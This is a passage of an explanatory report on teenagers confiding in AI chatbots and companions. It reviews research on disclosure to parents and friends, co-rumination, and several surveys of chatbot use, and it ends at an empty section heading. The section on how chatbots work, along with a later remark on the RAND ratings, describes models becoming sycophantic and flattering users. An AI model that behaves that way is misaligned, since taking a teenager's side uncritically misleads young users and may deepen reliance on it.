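# Teenagers confiding in AI companions, and the effect on support from family and friends

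## AI companions and the role of confiding in adolescence

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support, whether or not its makers built it for that. A fifteen-year-old who has fallen out with her best friend over remarks in a group chat might use ChatGPT this way. Late in the evening, she types out the story, pastes in a few of the messages and asks whether she was in the wrong. Within seconds, she gets a reply with a line of sympathy, a guess at how the friend may see things and an offer to help with an apology. She feels somewhat better and goes to sleep, and her parents don't know that there was a quarrel.

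Surveys find that many teenagers have conversations like this one. The effect on the girl's relationships depends largely on what she would have done otherwise. If she would have told her mother, her mother now knows less than she would have. If she would have rung another friend, the two of them have missed a talk that might have brought them closer. If she would have told nobody, she has had some comfort and nobody has lost anything. Judging how AI companions affect human support, meaning comfort, advice or practical help from parents, friends, other adults or professionals, therefore requires some understanding of how confiding affects relationships, which psychologists had studied for decades before chatbots were good enough to confide in.

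### Types of chatbot and what shapes their replies

Companion apps such as Replika offer the user an artificial friend or partner with a name and an appearance. Character role-play services such as Character.AI offer a large selection of characters, many of them created by other users. A teenager picks a fictional hero, a strict teacher or a boyfriend and plays out scenes with it. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are chatbots for many tasks, but teenagers may also use them as companions. For example, a teenager may open one for help with chemistry homework and stay to talk about a quarrel.

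All of these services use a language model, a program that generates text by continuing, piece by piece, the text it receives. The company that runs the service, or the user who designs a character, gives the model a persona by placing a description before the conversation, with a name, a temperament, a way of speaking and perhaps a backstory. The model's replies then follow that description, so the same model can produce the lines of a patient tutor or a jealous boyfriend.

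Memory works in a similar way. The model usually retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the service stores old messages, or short notes on them, and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when the user returns. The companion can then mention the friend by name a week after the quarrel and ask how things stand.

Developers also train the model to produce replies that people like. People compare alternative replies and mark the better one, or users press a thumbs-up button, and the developer uses these ratings to adjust the model. This makes chatbots more helpful and polite. It can also make them sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with and flatter the user, because people often prefer a reply that takes their side. The girl has told the chatbot her side of a quarrel, and nobody else is in the conversation to give the other side.

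How teenagers experience these features is harder to establish. For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) gathered 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities, filtered them by keyword, and used a language model to pick out those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. The writers described comfort, recognition and a chance to rehearse difficult situations, but also dependence and disruption to their schoolwork and social lives. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. Namvarpour and colleagues trace the impression of a two-way relationship, which they call perceived reciprocity, to features that correspond fairly closely to the ones above: replies fit what the user has just written, stored memory supplies a shared past, and the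 persona makes the companion seem like a particular individual.

The posts cannot show how common any of this is. Nobody verified the writers' ages, and in a check on 1,000 posts the classifier missed about a quarter of the posts that counted as teenage. The keyword search also skewed the sample toward posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so it probably includes few contented or indifferent users.

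### Telling, not mentioning and keeping secret

Disclosure is telling another party something personal that it would not otherwise know. *A Historical Overview of the Field*, a handbook chapter by Tilton-Weaver and Marshall on what parents ask and what adolescents tell them, separates two kinds that researchers have often treated as one. Routine disclosure covers what parents try to keep track of, such as where adolescents are, who they are with and what they are doing. Self-disclosure covers feelings, worries and other private experience. A girl who tells her parents that she won't be going to her friend's house on Saturday is making a routine disclosure, and she could easily do so without the self-disclosure that she is afraid nobody in her class likes her.

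Adolescents can also leave something untold in several ways: they avoid the subject, tell part of the story, answer only if a parent asks, keep a secret, or lie. The most useful distinction for the question of chatbots is between not mentioning something and keeping it secret. Someone who keeps a secret intends that the other person not find out, whereas a teenager can fail to mention something without intending to hide it. Kullberg, Keijsers and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants*, interviewed twelve Dutch adolescents and found examples of both. Ravi, aged 17 (the names are pseudonyms), had not told his parents about his mental health problems because at first he thought his state was normal. Amy, aged 19, deliberately hid her worry about her mother's health from her father because he was already worried.

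Keeping a secret and simply not mentioning something look the same to parents, but questionnaires can measure them separately. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, a meta-analysis of 31 longitudinal studies, treats disclosure and secrecy as related but separate factors, so an adolescent can tell her parents a good deal and still guard one subject closely. A teenager who has told a chatbot, but not her parents, about a quarrel may be hiding it from them, or she may feel that the matter is dealt with and not worth bringing up.

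### How confiding builds closeness

In 1988 the psychologists Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver described how closeness develops between two people. One person tells the other something personal, and feelings have more effect than facts. The listener responds with words, signs of emotion and disclosures of their own. The speaker then interprets the response, and feels closer to the listener if it seems understanding (it gets the speaker's situation right), validating (it confirms the speaker's worth as a person) and caring. Reis and Shaver gave this interpretation more weight than either the disclosure or the listener's actual response. A well-meant reply does little for closeness if the speaker takes it as a brush-off. Over many exchanges, people form a general sense of how close the relationship is.

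Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, tested the model with diaries. In their first study, 69 students at two American universities filled in a short form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more for a week. They rated how much they and the other person had disclosed, and how accepted and how close they had felt. The analysis covered 1,494 one-on-one encounters. Students felt closer when they had disclosed more, and also when their partner had. Feeling accepted, the measure of responsiveness, accounted for part of each link, but not all of it. A second study, which lasted two weeks and used broader measures, found that disclosing emotions predicted closeness better than disclosing facts.

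Students rated their own conversations, and one student supplied all four ratings for each encounter. A student in a warm mood may well have rated everything higher, including how much the partner revealed. The participants were also not young teenagers. However, the diaries recorded ordinary conversations within minutes, which a questionnaire at the end of a school year cannot do.

The finding about the partner's disclosures bears most directly on chatbots because it concerns reciprocity. A girl who tells a friend about a quarrel will often hear about the friend's quarrels in return, and a month later the friend may need to talk. Each then knows something about the other and has some practice at listening. This exchange matters less between parents and children. Kullberg and colleagues note that friendships and romances depend heavily on mutual confidences, while the bond with a parent rests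 more on long-standing roles and habits.

A chatbot can supply some of this sequence. It receives the disclosure and gives a reply that a teenager may well read as understanding, validating and caring. Reis and Shaver's model allows a feeling of closeness to arise even when the listener understands nothing, because it puts so much weight on the speaker's interpretation. But a chatbot has no quarrel of its own to confide, though a persona may invent one, and no bad week in which it needs the teenager's help. All of this is an inference from a model of human conversation, and none of the participants in the diary studies were talking to a machine.

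### What parents know and how they come to know it

Confiding in parents also informs them. Parental knowledge is what parents know about their child's whereabouts, friends, activities and troubles, and adolescents whose parents know more tend to get into less trouble with the law. Until the late 1990s, most researchers attributed this to monitoring, meaning parents keeping track of their children, and television advertisements promoted it. But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recount that the standard questionnaires measured how much parents really knew rather than what they did, on the assumption that parents who knew a lot must have been watching closely.

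In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) studied 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured what parents knew about their children separately from how they might have learned it: the child's own disclosure, the parents' questions, and rules that obliged the child to report. Parents' knowledge came mainly from disclosure, which was also the source most closely linked to delinquency. The pattern held in both the parents' and the children's answers, for both sexes, and whether or not the child was already in difficulties. Stattin and Kerr concluded that tracking and surveillance are not the best advice to give parents, and that better advice would need to start with what makes children willing to talk.

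Later work has mostly supported the central result. Researchers in Chile, the Philippines and the United States found that parents knew things when adolescents told them, and that parents who tried to monitor did not always learn much. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence*, an overview of a more recent Swedish project, also identifies disclosure as the strongest predictor of parental knowledge. It adds that parents often overestimate how much they know and how much their children tell them.

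Critics have questioned what Stattin and Kerr measured and what follows from it. Stattin and Kerr described their scale as a measure of voluntary disclosure, but Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out that only one of its items asked about willingness, and other researchers later found that some items measured secrecy. Including the secrecy items can change the results. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control as Predictors* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries, including Italy, Kenya, Thailand and the United States, at ages 13, 15 and 16. With the secrecy items in the scale, parents' questions did not predict how much adolescents disclosed later. Without them, adolescents whose parents asked more questions later disclosed more. Parents' rules made no difference in the main analysis, but adolescents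 who perceived manipulation through guilt or the withdrawal of affection felt overcontrolled, and those who felt overcontrolled told their parents less.

Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, called it premature to conclude from the Swedish findings, as some readers had, that parents have little influence, because parents' behavior may itself affect whether a child talks to them. Selçuk and colleagues' results support this objection. Stattin and Kerr had also measured everything at one point in time, so their data could not show whether talking to parents keeps children out of trouble or whether children who stay out of trouble have less reason to be silent.

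Another objection is that monitoring may do some good even when parents learn nothing from it. A teenager who knows that her phone shares its location may avoid certain places whether or not her father opens the map. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025) accept that most of what parents know comes from disclosure. They found only three studies of how much of the link between monitoring and adolescents' behaviour is explained by parental knowledge. Where they could calculate a share, it was between 6% and 34%. These percentages are uncertain because they rest on so few studies, only one of which measured monitoring first, then knowledge, then behaviour.

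The Swedish findings show how much parents depend on what their children tell them, so parents could lose their main source of information if children tell a chatbot instead. But the research on monitoring mostly concerns routine matters, such as where the child is, with whom, and doing what. A girl who tells a chatbot how hurt she feels may still tell her mother where she will be on Saturday. The findings therefore do not show that feelings confided to a chatbot would otherwise have reached the parents.

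### The shift from parents towards friends

Adolescents tell their parents somewhat less as they grow older, with or without chatbots. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence* reports that disclosure to parents fell by 0.15 standard deviations over the course of the studies, while secrecy rose by 0.19. Parental knowledge fell by 0.25, and parents' control, meaning rules about reporting to them, fell by 0.40, more than disclosure did. Researchers usually call a change of 0.2 standard deviations small and 0.5 medium. Psychologists regard telling parents less as a normal part of becoming independent, since adolescents begin to treat feelings and bodily matters as private.

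Friends and siblings also become confidants during adolescence, apparently in addition to parents rather than in their place. In American research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe, younger adolescents disclosed more to their mothers than to their siblings, and by late adolescence they disclosed to both equally. Kullberg and colleagues cite a survey of about 188,000 Dutch adolescents in which 81% would turn to a parent when they faced difficulties and 65% would turn to friends. Fewer would go to a relative (35%), an adult they trusted at school (20%) or a professional (8%). These answers describe what adolescents would do, which may differ from what they do. Still, a teenager who tells her parents less at sixteen than at twelve, and uses a chatbot at sixteen, would probably have told them less anyway.

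### Co-rumination

Talking to friends about problems can turn into what psychologists call co-rumination, in which two friends discuss a problem at length, return to it repeatedly, speculate about what else may go wrong and dwell on how bad it feels. Much of the research uses a questionnaire by the psychologist Amanda Rose, which asks adolescents how they talk with their closest friend, for instance whether they try to work out every bad thing that might happen. Adolescents with high scores often have closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. Girls often score higher than boys. There is evidence that co-rumination can also leave the best friend with more symptoms.

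Recent work weakens the case that co-rumination, or dwelling on problems together, brings friends closer but lowers their mood. *More benefits than costs* (2026), a Utrecht University study, followed 510 Dutch adolescents, in two groups with mean ages of 11.6 and 17.8, through four waves of questionnaires. As in earlier studies, adolescents who co-ruminated more than others had better friendships but more depressive symptoms. However, in periods when adolescents co-ruminated more than was usual for them, their friendships were better than usual and they were no more depressed. A rise in co-rumination did not predict any later change in mood or friendship.

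One would expect this if some adolescents, perhaps those inclined to worry, are both sadder and more likely to have long talks about problems, without the talks making them sadder. The evidence is not conclusive, because four waves of questionnaires could miss a drop in mood that lasts a day or two.

In *Identifying Problem-Talk and Co-rumination in Adolescents' Social Networks*, Malamut and Andrews (2026) asked 579 Finnish pupils, with an average age of 14, which classmates they discussed problems or feelings with and how they talked with each one. More than half (56%) named two or more classmates, and 22% named nobody, though some of these may have had friends outside the class. Pupils who named more classmates reported closer and more satisfying friendships, as did pupils who co-ruminated more. But pupils who co-ruminated more also reported more symptoms of anxiety and depression, while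 those with more confidants reported, if anything, fewer. The data come from a single point in time, and the link with co-rumination may arise because unhappy pupils have more problems to discuss. Still, the results suggest that having people to confide in is different from going over problems with them repeatedly, a distinction that older studies of a single best friend could not easily make. *Reconceptualizing co-rumination* (2026), a theoretical article accepted by *Psychological Review*, likewise urges researchers to look beyond the trade-off between closer friendships and worse symptoms and consider who is talking and in what circumstances.

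A friend eventually gets tired of hearing about the same quarrel or wants to talk about something else. A chatbot can keep discussing it for as long as the user keeps typing, and training on approval may favour replies that agree with the user. None of these studies measured whether repeatedly discussing problems with a chatbot has the same harms as co-rumination. It is hard to see how these conversations could provide co-rumination's best-established benefit, a closer friendship with the other person.

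### Whom adolescents confide in: a small Dutch study

Most of this research looks at one relationship at a time. To study a whole circle of confidants, Kullberg and colleagues interviewed twelve Dutch adolescents aged 15 to 21 and 23 of their parents between December 2022 and March 2023. Each adolescent worked through a grid of 16 distressing topics, such as school, bodily worries, family conflict and mental health, and 17 possible confidants. A green card meant they would definitely discuss the topic with that person, an orange card that they might if the person asked, and a red card that they would not.

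On average across the topics, mothers received a green card 75.6% of the time, friends 51.8%, psychologists 48.5% and fathers 44.7%. A mixed category of "others", which included partners, classmates and God, received one 54.8% of the time. Teachers and family doctors received one about 10% of the time, and neighbours never did.

A sample of twelve is too small to support a ranking of confidants. In the rows for mothers and friends, each adolescent accounts for about eight percentage points. The gap between psychologists and fathers is under four points, less than one participant could shift alone, and the researchers did not compare confidants statistically. They also note that in an earlier study with a large sample, best friends ranked first, ahead of mothers and fathers. The group was also unusual. Nine of the twelve had recently seen a psychologist, which explains much of the high ranking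 for psychologists. The mean age was 18.3, which means many were legally adults. All of them had at least one person to confide in, so the study provides no evidence about teenagers who have nobody.

The grid had no entry for chatbots, and ChatGPT had been public for only a few weeks when the interviews began. The closest entries were searching for information online, which got a green card 23.1% of the time, and talking to other people online, which got one 0.7% of the time. These adolescents looked up information about health, identity and mental health, but hardly ever discussed these topics with strangers online.

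The interviews show that adolescents were helped most to talk when the other person asked and the relationship was warm. Sebastian, 16, would tell friends about his feelings if they noticed his expression and asked, but would not start the conversation himself. Adolescents often held back because they did not want to burden a worried parent or found the subject embarrassing. Some expected a bad reaction. Nia, 15, avoided the school psychologist because she had noticed that what her friends said there got back to their parents. Others thought the problem too minor to mention, or had a father who was never around at the right time.

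When the teenagers did talk, they mostly wanted comfort. They welcomed advice in particular situations, such as trouble with schoolwork, but found it irrelevant when they were upset. Kullberg and colleagues caution, citing other research, that sympathy can turn into co-rumination if no one offers a different view of the problem.

All the parents described not knowing whether to ask or to leave their child in peace. Sofia's father wanted both to hug her and to give her the space she needed. Parents also did not reliably know whom their children confided in. In eight of the eleven families where the researchers could compare both accounts, parent and child differed on this. Both mothers and fathers underestimated how much adolescents told their fathers and siblings, and some parents wrongly believed that their child confided freely in friends.

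## What teenagers tell chatbots and whom else they tell

Unlike the Dutch interviews, several surveys since 2025, most of them American, have asked young people directly about chatbots. Their best-known figures range from 12% to 72%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers worded their questions and whom they based the percentages on.

### The 72% figure

The highest figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. It surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 (Robb and Mann, 2025, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*). Of these teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 52% used one at least a few times a month, and 13% used one every day.

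The teenagers first read a definition of companions as digital friends or characters for personal conversation. It gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that ChatGPT or Claude could count if someone used them as companions. It excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. A teenager who had once told ChatGPT about a quarrel could fairly answer yes, but one who had only used it for a history essay may also have answered yes, by mistake, after not reading the definition closely.

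Michael Robb, who heads research at Common Sense Media, shared this doubt. In Klein (2025), *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot*, he said that some teenagers might have confused companions with the language models behind them, such as ChatGPT, though he still thought it likely that many teenagers used companions. Another question in the survey gives his doubt some support. When teenagers chose descriptions of how they used or saw companions, 46% picked "a tool or program", and only 33% picked any kind of social interaction or relationship. The 33% is probably a better estimate of companionship than the 72%. It includes teenagers who had used a companion to practise conversation (18% of all teenagers), for emotional or mental health support (12%), for role-play (12%), as a friend (9%) and for romance or flirting (8%).

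The survey also included a question related to displacement, a fall in confiding in people caused by chatbot use. Of the 758 teenagers who had used companions, 33% had at some point discussed something important or serious with one instead of with a real person. About half of these had done so only once or twice, while 4% of users did so frequently. The 33% and 4% are equivalent to about 24% and 3% of all the teenagers surveyed. Robb told Klein that the number worried him and that he would not want it to grow. But the question did not establish whether a suitable person was available or whether the teenager talked to somebody later.

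Two other results are easy to misread. Only 24% of users said they had ever shared personal or private information with a companion, fewer than had discussed something serious with one. It is hard to discuss a serious problem without revealing anything private, but the question's examples included a real name and location as well as secrets, so many teenagers may have thought only of identifying details. In the other result, 31% found conversations with companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, but only 10% found them more satisfying. Both percentages include teenagers who had never used a companion. Klein's article nevertheless reports that about a third of users found companions more satisfying than friends.

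In its press release for the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), Common Sense Media backed legislation to ban companions for minors. However, Robb and Mann give the question wording and respondent base for every result, including those that give less support to a ban. For example, 80% of users spent more time with friends than with companions, and 6% spent more time with companions.

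### Feelings, health, the future and social practice

Common Sense Media's later survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covers more subjects and younger children. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, recruiting them through their parents, who belonged to a panel of randomly selected adults. The 1,032 children who used AI said how often they used it for each of several purposes. The table gives the share of them who had ever used it for each purpose, and the last column gives that share recalculated for all 1,204 children.

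| Subject | AI users aged 9–12 | AI users aged 13–15 | AI users aged 16–17 | All AI users | All children surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health or body | 42% | 60% | 75% | 57% | 49% |
| Decisions about the future | 36% | 54% | 64% | 49% | 42% |
| Practising conversation or social skills | 35% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 34% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 29% | 39% | 48% | 37% | 32% |

Every use rises with age, and use for health information rises most steeply. But the survey counted the summaries above search results as AI, and more children had used these (75%) than chatbots (67%). A child who searches for the causes of a rash and reads the summary has received health information from AI without confiding in a chatbot. The figure for feelings is less likely to have this problem, because children can't easily discuss their feelings with a search summary.

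Many of the children who discussed feelings or problems with AI did so rarely. Of all AI users, 5% did it daily, 8% weekly, 10% monthly and 14% less than once a month. Boys and girls were equally likely to have done it, at 37% each, but the share was 49% in households with less than $50,000 a year and 28% in households with $100,000 or more. Poorer families may have less access to counselling or less time at home together, but the survey did not test either explanation.

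Pew Research Center found much lower figures. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Pew asked those who used chatbots whether they had ever used them for each of eight purposes. Of all teenagers, 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, 47% for fun, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. The share who had used them for emotional support or advice was 21% among Black teenagers, 13% among Hispanic teenagers and 8% among white teenagers. In the Common Sense survey, however, Hispanic AI users were the most likely to discuss feelings, and Black and white users differed little, so it is not clear which groups confide most.

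Some teenagers use chatbots to prepare for conversations with people. In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had practised a skill with a companion and then used it in real life. The most common skills were starting conversations (18%), giving advice (14%) and expressing emotions (13%). Most companion users (60%) said they did not use companions for practice. These figures are self-reported, and nobody observed whether the teenagers' conversations had improved.

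### Mental health advice

The most detailed American evidence on whom young people tell comes from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* by a team led by the research organisation RAND. The researchers invited 1,727 people aged 12 to 21 to take an online survey in November 2025, and 1,009 did. They gave examples of chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Snapchat's My AI and Character.AI, and asked respondents whether they had ever used one. They asked those who had whether they had ever asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, which the question explained as advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed.

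After weighting to match the population, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice, or about 8.2 million young Americans. The question's wording covers much more than illness. It would count a student who asked how to calm down before an exam as well as one with severe depression. Of those who had asked for advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly, including 5.8% who did so daily or almost daily, and the rest hardly ever did. Two-thirds found the advice somewhat helpful and a quarter very helpful, though McBain and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect flattery by the chatbot.

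Adults aged 18 to 21 made up about 40% of the weighted sample and were the most likely to have asked a chatbot for advice, at 24.1%. Excluding them leaves a rate of about 16% among minors aged 12 to 17, noticeably lower than the headline rate.

An earlier survey by the same team, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. McBain and colleagues date it to 2024 and describe an increase of almost half in one year. Other accounts date it to early 2025, which would make the interval less than a year. An increase is plausible on either date, but the change in wording makes its size uncertain.

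### Putting the figures on one base

Most of these percentages exclude either teenagers who don't use chatbots or those who use them but not for advice. The next table converts the main results to percentages of everyone surveyed.

| Survey | Age and date | What respondents had done | Published figure | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | 13–17, April–May 2025 | Used a companion for emotional or mental health support | 12% of all | 12% |
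| Robb and Mann | 13–17, April–May 2025 | Taken a serious matter to a companion instead of a person | 33% of companion users | 24% |
| McClain and colleagues | 13–17, September–October 2025 | Got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 18% of chatbot users | 12% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, November 2025 | Asked a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% of all | 19.2% |
| McBain and colleagues | 12–21, November 2025 | Asked for such advice and told no one | 63.3% of those who asked | 12% |
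| Common Sense Media | 9–17, March 2026 | Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users | 32% |

The three surveys from 2025 agree fairly well on the share of teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support. The share is 12% in two of them and about 16% in the RAND survey after excluding adults. Random variation in samples of this size could account for much of the remaining gap.

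The census of March 2026 is the outlier. Changing the base does not close the gap, and counting only teenagers widens it, since about 35% of all those aged 13 to 15 and 44% of those aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or problems with AI. Use may have grown between the surveys, but it is unlikely to have tripled. The wording of the questions probably matters more. The girl who asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong has certainly discussed a personal problem, but she may not think of it as emotional support, still less mental health advice. The answer options also differed. Pew offered yes or no, whereas Common Sense Media offered a scale that ended in "less than once a month", which may have prompted children to remember a single occasion.

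The broader wording has an advantage for measuring confiding, because a teenager can disclose something without wanting help with it. The 12% is therefore probably too low, though the 32% includes children who mentioned a problem to a chatbot only once.

### Whom else they tell

McBain and colleagues also asked the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot whether they had told anyone about it. No one had been told by 63.3%, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Respondents could give more than one answer. Since only 36.7% had told anyone, at least 8% must have told both a friend and an adult, so at most 9% had told an adult but no friend. Of everyone surveyed, about 12% had sought advice and told no one, and about 3% had sought it and told an adult.

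These figures come from 184 people, 78 of whom were aged 18 to 21. With a sample of that size, the 63.3% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The researchers found no clear difference in disclosure by age or sex, but with so few people they could have missed a substantial one.

The question was whether respondents had told anyone that they had confided in a chatbot, not whether they had told anyone about the problem. The 63.3% includes both a girl who describes a quarrel to her mother in full but doesn't mention that she asked ChatGPT about it first, and a boy who has told no human being that he is depressed. The question also didn't distinguish keeping chatbot use secret from just not mentioning it. Someone who hardly ever asks a chatbot for advice may see no more reason to mention it than a web search. McBain and colleagues know of no comparable study of how many young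 people tell their parents about help from a counsellor, so it is hard to judge whether 63.3% is unusually high.

Some evidence suggests that chatbot users are not cut off from professional help. Among respondents who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the previous six months, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for advice. Among the others, the rate works out at about 17%. Distressed young people probably try several sources of help at once. Some doctors therefore have patients who also take advice from a chatbot, and since few users tell an adult, many of those doctors probably don't know.

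Common Sense Media asked all 1,204 children whom they would choose to turn to first. For feelings or personal problems, 56% named a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot, while 5% would turn to no one. A larger share, 12%, would ask a chatbot first about health. That figure was 19% at ages 16 and 17, and 27% among children who used AI every day. For decisions about the future, 75% would go first to an adult and 5% to a chatbot.

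Far fewer children named AI as their first choice (5%) than had ever discussed their feelings with it (32%). Most of the 32% seem to use AI as a second or third resort, or when the people they would prefer are asleep or busy. But the question was hypothetical, and a child may sincerely name her mother as her first choice yet still open an app at eleven at night because it is easier.

Children often keep bad experiences with chatbots from adults too. In the same survey, 17% of chatbot users said that a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not all right or not meant for their age. The last time this happened, 33% of them told a trusted adult, 53% did not, and the rest preferred not to say.

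### The United States, Brazil and France

Nearly all of this evidence is American. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), from the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, reports a survey of about 2,850 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France, conducted in November and December 2025. Only teenagers who had used a chatbot could take part, so the survey cannot show how common chatbot use is in each country.

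About three in ten of the American users and a third of the Brazilians often used chatbots to express thoughts and feelings, against about one in seven of the French. The researchers also asked teenagers who had sought personal advice from a chatbot how often they did so on particular subjects:

| Subject of advice sought frequently | United States | Brazil | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 28% | 34% | 14% |
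| Mental health and wellbeing | 27% | 35% | 13% |
| Relationships | 27% | 27% | 12% |
| College or career | 32% | 38% | 14% |
| Lifestyle and daily routines | 31% | 38% | 14% |

Within each country, similar shares of teenagers bring each subject to chatbots, and relationships are not the main subject anywhere. The differences between countries are larger but harder to interpret. Brazilian teenagers reported using chatbots more for almost everything, including searching and schoolwork, and were more enthusiastic about AI in general. Their higher figures for personal advice may reflect this enthusiasm as much as a greater willingness to confide.

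Bickham and colleagues also asked whether teenagers had sought advice on the same subject from people, which none of the other surveys did. Nearly three-quarters of the Americans and Brazilians had also asked a parent, and about two-thirds had asked a friend. In France the figures were 55% and 56%. About four in ten in the United States and Brazil had asked a counsellor or therapist, roughly twice the French share. These results suggest that most teenagers seek advice from people as well as from chatbots, though a sizeable minority in each country had not asked a parent. They do not show whom teenagers asked first, or whether they told their parents as much as they told the chatbot.

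Teenagers describe very different conversations with chatbots. A 14-year-old French boy asked a chatbot about a disagreement with a friend, and it told him to talk to the friend. A 16-year-old Brazilian girl had ChatGPT write her replies to a boy she was in love with, because she couldn't talk to him herself. A 13-year-old Brazilian boy asked a chatbot about how he felt, physically and emotionally, because his parents worked a lot and he had no friends.

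Teenagers who use chatbots daily confide in them much more than less frequent users do. In the United States, 49% of daily users frequently shared personal thoughts and feelings with the chatbot they used most, compared with 18% of less frequent users. In Brazil the figures were 39% and 17%. Among American daily users, 49% also felt they had developed a close relationship with the chatbot, compared with 17% of less frequent users. Frequent contact may create this sense of closeness, or teenagers who feel close to a chatbot may use it more.

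The surveys differ on whether boys or girls confide more in chatbots. Bickham and colleagues found that American boys were more likely than girls to express thoughts and feelings to chatbots often (35% against 26%), and that boys asked more often for advice on every subject. In the RAND survey, 25.0% of girls and young women had sought mental health advice from chatbots, against about 14% of boys and young men. Common Sense Media found no difference between boys and girls in discussing feelings. One possible explanation, which none of the surveys tested, is that more girls have asked for help when they felt bad, while the boys who confide in chatbots do so more often.

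### Loneliness

Children who use AI more often also report more loneliness. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 47% of weekly users, 44% of monthly users and 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. Average happiness, on a scale from zero to ten, was 7.9 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI.

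AI users who were lonely at least sometimes were also more likely to have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI (45%) than those who were hardly ever or never lonely (31%). The figure was 48% for children who found it very or pretty hard to make friends and 31% for those who found it not at all hard. Even among children who were often lonely, most would go to a person first, but 14% named a chatbot as their first choice for such conversations, compared with 3% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely.

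Common Sense Media notes that a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI, which would be a selection effect. Age may also contribute to the link. Older teenagers use AI more than nine-year-olds, and if they are also lonelier for other reasons, AI use and loneliness would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 25% agreed that it sometimes understood them better than most people did, compared with only 3% of other AI users. That 25% amounts to about 8% of all the children surveyed. If feeling understood creates closeness, as Reis and Shaver argue, these children may well feel close to a chatbot. But they may already have felt misunderstood before they turned to it.

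### How much time they spend

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) uses data recorded on children's devices as they used them, which avoids surveys' reliance on memory. The data come from Aura, a company that sells an app for parents to monitor their children's devices and employs several of the researchers. They cover 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 between September 2024 and April 2025, and were collected mainly through a keyboard that registers typing in each app.

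Of the children, 31.9% had used a generative AI app, a category that includes chatbots. The share was 42.0% at ages 13 and 14, and 50.4% at ages 15 to 17. The median user spent about eleven seconds a day (0.18 minutes) on these apps, and three-quarters of users averaged less than a minute. The mean was 2.37 minutes because a few children used the apps far more than the rest, with the heaviest user averaging nearly three hours a day.

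A median of eleven seconds a day fits a teenager who asks a question or two every week better than one who has a long conversation every night. The figure is probably too low, because the method missed chatbots opened in a web browser and messages spoken aloud. Since it relied mainly on typing, it would also have missed much of the time spent reading replies. Families who pay for monitoring may restrict their children's use more than others do. The data are also old for such a fast-changing technology.

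The logs are also relevant to Robb's doubt about the 72%. ChatGPT was by far the most popular app, with 1,632 users. Of the 17 apps that at least ten children had used, seven were marketed as companions, among them PolyBuzz with 172 users and Character.AI with 128. The user counts for all seven add up to 423. Even if these were 423 different teenagers aged 13 to 17, they would be only about one in eight of the 3,385 teenagers of that age in the data. Unless teenagers mostly reach companion services through a browser, the great majority of those who told Common Sense Media they had used a companion must have meant ChatGPT or something similar.

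### What these methods miss

Neither the surveys nor the logs show what teenagers write to chatbots or what the chatbots reply. The survey answer "feelings or personal problems" covers both a complaint about a maths teacher and a report of abuse at home, and a teenager who ticks it may have typed one sentence or many pages. Among children who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% told Common Sense Media that a chatbot had given them information about where to get mental health support. Only the conversations could show whether the other 61% needed this information, or received it and forgot. The Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues collected describe conversations in detail, but the posters chose what to include and how to describe it.

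These figures may also understate how many teenagers confide in chatbots and how many keep it to themselves, because a teenager who has told nobody has some reason not to reveal it in a survey either. All three organisations behind the main American surveys reached minors through a parent or another adult in the household, who had to agree first. In Pew's survey, 449 of the 2,067 eligible parents did not give the researchers permission to contact their child, and some of the teenagers who answered may have had a parent in the room.

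## Why teenagers choose a chatbot to confide in

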